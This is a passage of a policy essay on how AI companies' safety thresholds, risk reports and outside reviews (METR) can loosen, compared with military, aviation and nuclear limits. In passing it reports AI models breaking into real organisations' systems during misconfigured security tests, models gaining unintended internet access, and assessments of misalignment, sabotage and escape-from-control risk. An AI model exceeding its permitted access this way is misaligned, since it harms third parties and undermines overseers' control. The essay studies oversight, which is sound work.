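Williams and Freund concluded that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They added that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still ended up with a more positive view than they began with, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The Pentagon used a similar argument when it dropped the casualty cutoff. In both cases, the weakness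 of a limit is a good reason to fix or replace it, but not evidence that the institution can do without one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 it replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

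OpenAI also narrowed the framework's scope. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, choosing to handle it through its usage rules instead. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given further training for a particular purpose.

The most disputed clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

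Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the revision, the company described AI safety as a global public good. It argued that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, so its own adoption of them might depend on what the others did.

By early 2025, all three companies had made some of their limits conditional on their rivals' behaviour. Koessler and colleagues had warned a year earlier that if companies measure the risk they add against the risk that competitors will create anyway, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Standards across the industry can therefore fall without any company breaking its own policy. The policies can also raise standards, since Anthropic now promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable.

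In September 2025, DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Before then, it could have used such a model throughout its own laboratories without the review required for a public release.

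OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after a failure in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and in November it set out new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff must now write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. These rules change and widen the approval process, but a safety case contains no fixed limit on risk, so its strictness depends on who accepts the argument.

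### Who checks the estimates?

Unlike military planners, AI developers cannot check their forecasts against actual deaths, because no model has caused a catastrophe on the scale they describe. They can, however, have outsiders examine their reasoning, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did several times for Anthropic in 2026.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons, so any risk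 estimates for those months had assumed better protection than it had.

The ratings "low" and "very low" are not defined by numbers, and Anthropic's policy does not say at which rating it would stop. Instead, the company decides whether the benefits justify the risk. By its own account, it now accepts more risk of this kind than it did in 2025, without having crossed any written limit. Some of the increase may reflect more careful assessment, and more capable models may also bring larger benefits.

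METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research, partly because the report relied on weak survey evidence. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks were not hard enough. Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. When a model passes nearly every test, the results don't show how much more it can do, which makes a capability threshold hard to apply.

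In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low rating depends mainly on the models' abilities, which are changing faster than the other factors. The review was fairly light because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

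### How fast is twice as fast?

The November dispute was about the one research threshold that the February policy had kept. Under the original wording, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall. In April Anthropic said it had always meant the second and called the change in wording a clarification.

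Ajeya Cotra of METR has calculated how far apart the two readings are (Cotra, 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Under the first reading, the company would have crossed the threshold when its researchers worked twice as fast.

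Anthropic had a good reason for its choice, because the danger comes from the speed of AI progress, not the convenience of researchers. But the ambiguous definition allowed a several-fold difference in when the safeguards would apply. By July, the policy covered progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, which makes the threshold easier to reach. The comparison had also changed, to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. That rate is probably higher than the 2018 to 2024 average, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

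In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR then spent months examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

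METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Its estimates ranged from 1.3 times the old pace, which would leave the company well short of the threshold, to 3 times, which would put it far past.

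Outsiders can't determine for themselves whether the thresholds have held. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since a leak of research methods would speed up the race that Anthropic says it fears, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's word.

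Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is a sufficient check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker than that of its power, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, October and November. Unlike General Austin, who could refuse strikes against Islamic State but apparently never did, METR has no power to refuse.

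Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version of its filing to sell shares, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the new version, it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day before the new filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort.

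Declaring a threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast is cautious and unusual. No force in the bombing campaigns announced that it had passed a limit before the evidence required it to. But the consequences are lighter than they might have been under the old policy. Anthropic must now pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. At this threshold, it recommends security that could resist well-resourced attackers, roughly what experts at the research organisation RAND call SL4, but it has not committed to reaching that standard unless its competitors do.

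On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. The company had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier, though it had made clear in April that it could still choose to. A pause in general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from using its newest models for its own research, which is the activity the threshold is meant to cover.

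## What would stop an AI harm threshold from loosening unnoticed?

Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026 without a rule requiring it to, and no rule prevents it from resuming them. A company's own limit can loosen in the same ways as a casualty cutoff. Someone can raise it, estimates can come out lower, use can grow, or a reviewer can grant every exception. Each has a possible safeguard, but most of these work better for frequent harms, such as dangerous medical advice, than for catastrophes that have never happened.

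### A cap on the total

In Gaza, a limit of 20 civilians per strike did not restrict the number of strikes, and the army had dropped the daily cap that did. Similarly, a limit on harm per use of an AI system does not limit total harm. Suppose a company accepts one serious harm per million uses of a chatbot. With the same model and threshold, it accepts 10 expected harms a year at 10 million uses and 1,000 at a billion.

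Suppose the company also caps the total at 100 expected harms a year. The permitted rate is then one in a million or 100 divided by the number of uses that year, whichever is lower.

| Uses per year | Expected harms at one per million | Highest rate allowed with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
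| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Below 100 million uses, the cap has no effect because the limit per use is stricter. At 10 million uses, for example, the cap alone would permit a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. Above 100 million, the rate must fall tenfold each time use grows tenfold. The company can fix the most common failures, switch off the functions that cause them or grow more slowly. If it does none of these, someone has to raise the cap, and that decision can be traced to a person and a date.

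The cap has to cover all of a company's models together, or the count would start again from zero with each release. Even then, five developers that each had a cap of 100 expected harms a year could together cause 500, and only a government could limit that total.

American regulators face the same problem with satellites. According to Ailor (2020), the preferred way to dispose of a satellite in low orbit is to let it fall back into the atmosphere. Since 2001, a government guideline has allowed each falling object at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. At that limit, 100 objects a year would injure or kill about one person a century, and 10,000 objects a year about one person a year. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated in its *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) that by 2035 falling debris could injure or kill 0.6 people a year. Another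 agency reviews American spacecraft one at a time, an approach that the FAA notes "does not account for cumulative risk".

The estimate assumes that companies launch all 12 of the large satellite networks they had proposed by 2021, and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites reaches the ground. SpaceX reports that none of it does. If SpaceX is right, the added risk is minimal, so even a cumulative limit depends on someone checking the forecast.

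A cap can also stop useful growth. If a billion uses of a medical chatbot save 50,000 lives and cause 1,000 deaths, stopping at 100 million uses would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The company should be able to raise the cap, but it would have to show that the chatbot really saves that many lives.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

US forces have rarely compared their casualty estimates with the casualties that followed. Checking an estimate is harder for an AI developer before release, because a failure rate of one in a million is too low for ordinary tests to confirm. If 1,000 test queries produce no failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. It would need about 3 million queries without a failure to be as confident that the rate is below one in a million.

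Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get around this. They measured the probability that each test query would draw a dangerous answer from a model, even when that probability was tiny. They then worked out how the highest probabilities rose with the number of queries, and extended the trend from 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query in a large set were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

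With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 100 harms could mean 10 or 1,000. Still, a developer who used the method would know roughly how wrong it tends to be, which no commander with a casualty estimate knows. But the researchers checked only whether a model would write something dangerous, not whether anyone used it to hurt people. The Pentagon's weapons tests have a similar gap.

To count actual harms, a developer would need reports from users, hospitals and courts as well as searches of its own records, because searches can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found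 three such incidents. It missed a fourth, which staff found only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

AI developers could learn from events that nearly caused harm, as aviation does. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ground on the same approach. That crew told its own company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes on the FAA's behalf, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. The number of lives this has saved is hard to estimate because radar, training and cockpit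 alarms improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't show how often such mistakes happen. AI developers could use a similar system to report events such as the gap in Anthropic's filters, since other companies' filters might have the same gap.

### Letting the upper end decide

An officer who approves a strike sees one number, even if the true toll could be twice as high. A developer could report a range and compare the upper end with the threshold. Take two chatbots, each with a limit of one serious harm per million uses:

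| | Uses checked | Harms found | Best estimate per million | 95% range per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 million | 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.92 |
| Chatbot B | 2 million | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

A and B both pass if the rule uses the best estimate. If it uses the upper end of the range, only A passes, and B's developer has a reason to collect more data. Under the best-estimate rule, that developer has a reason to stop collecting data as soon as the number is low enough. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was above the company's threshold, so a rule based on the upper end would have required the company to treat the threshold as crossed.

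Using the upper end of the range moves the pressure from the estimate to the range, which an optimistic analyst can make too narrow. For changes to nuclear plants, the NRC compares its limits with average estimates instead of the upper end. It asks for more analysis the closer a result comes to a limit, and suggests stricter limits as one option when the analysis has left out some danger. That option suits AI developers, whose tests may miss abilities that a model does not display.

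### A record of every change

The US military's current counting rules are classified. An AI developer could instead publish every change to its thresholds, its test methods and the list of people who may approve a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section listing the changes to the company's policy since the last report, including revised thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

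Such a list shows that a limit moved, but not how far. AI developers can measure the distance more easily than armies can, because they can keep a model and test it again. If a model exceeds the threshold on the old test but not on the new one, the new test is looser, whatever the reason for adopting it. The new test may also be more accurate, but the company would have to make that case in public.

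The NRC announces some changes before making them. It published a draft of its guide to plant changes on 7 April 2017, took comments until 22 May and answered them in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*. California lets AI developers justify a change after making it. Advance notice gives opponents time to object, but it does not prevent loosening, as the NRC's recent proposals show.

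Like the newly proposed test for plant changes, the NRC's existing guide limits both the risk that a change adds and the plant's total risk. The risk model must include the effects of earlier changes, so an operator cannot assess each one as if it were the first. The regulator keeps the boundaries "blurry" so that it can use its judgement, but an operator approving its own change may not exceed them. AI companies, by contrast, can now both set the limit and decide when to make exceptions. Under the nuclear model, a company could approve small increases in risk itself, up to a fixed total, and would need outside approval for anything more.

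Exceptions need a record too. Rumsfeld and Austin seem to have approved every request that reached them, and outsiders learned this only because officers talked. A developer could publish how many times staff asked to skip a test, extend a deadline or release a model with a known weakness, and how many of those requests were refused. It would take years for these figures to be informative, because a reviewer who refuses one request in ten would still approve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time. A quicker check would be to slip in a few invented requests that deserve refusal, much as inspectors carry fake weapons through airport security.

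Emergency changes should expire. Israel loosened its limits on acceptable harm within hours of the 7 October attack, and they were still much looser 14 months later. If a company relaxes a safeguard because a rival has released something dangerous, it could have the change expire after 30 days, for example, unless someone renews it. But renewal can become a habit. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for more than two decades. Renewal would work better if it required new evidence and the signature of someone who had not approved the original change.

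### Who makes the estimate

In Charles Dunlap's example, planners can adjust an estimate from 31 to below 30 because the same people want the strike and calculate the estimate. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies had to hire auditors to measure their factories' pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher.

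The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, which evaluates development programmes. At 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the headline result does not show which mattered most. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that catastrophic risk is low.

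AI developers have separated the two roles only in part. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, other leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, but that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

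Outside reviewers have caught errors. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which made its model look slightly less capable. METR also said clearly that it accepted the "very low" rating only because of what people had since learned about the model. The Gujarat auditors were less candid under the old system. But as Gyges objects, Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. If all developers paid into a fund and a public body assigned the evaluators, developers could no longer choose their own, though there may be too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to make much difference yet. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

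### Where the comparison with war fails

An army could validate its estimates within months if it wanted to, because it carries out thousands of strikes and the dead can be counted, at least in principle. But AI developers argue most about thresholds for events that have never happened. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 a year, ten years would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, and a company could be falsely reassured, as NASA's managers were by 24 safe shuttle flights.

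For these dangers, a developer can check only the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether filters were working or whether a model got out of its test environment. Even those steps are difficult to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish evidence first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt, a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

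A cap on total risk still makes sense for rare events, because small probabilities add up. If twenty models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 500, though that figure is only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate it.

Commanders and AI companies also have different motives. A commander may accept harm to civilians only for a military advantage. A company also earns money from the model it releases, while some of the people at risk, such as poisoning victims, may never have used it. The company is therefore under pressure to produce a low estimate for as long as the product sells, whereas the pressure on a commander should ease when the fighting stops. However, injured people can sue a company or stop buying from it, and the families of those killed in an air strike seldom have either option. Users of an AI system also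 benefit from it, while people who live next to a target rarely benefit from the strike.

The safeguards are more useful for AI than for war because a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it the day it finds that harm is above the forecast, while nobody can recall a bomb. The company loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

### Room to be wrong

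Companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew much about the dangers, so some were bound to be wrong. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during a security test, the company said its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company that could not change its rules quickly would have had to keep using ones it knew were inadequate.

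Thresholds that are too strict also cause problems. Anthropic's three-month deadline for evaluations led to rushed tests, and filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate biologists. A cap on total harm that is set too low gives a company a reason to undercount, which would spoil the records that the other safeguards depend on. It may therefore be better to count harms for a year before setting the cap.

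Most of the safeguards, such as a log, an expiry date and a count of exceptions, control how a company changes a threshold but leave it free to choose the new one. Companies could also tighten limits at once but publish any loosening 45 days ahead, about as long as the NRC allowed for comments in 2017. Sometimes it will be unclear whether a change loosens or tightens a limit, as when Anthropic replaced fixed tests with written arguments. A company racing a competitor would object that it cannot wait 45 days, but it could use the emergency route, and the old limit would return after a month unless someone else agreed to renew the change.
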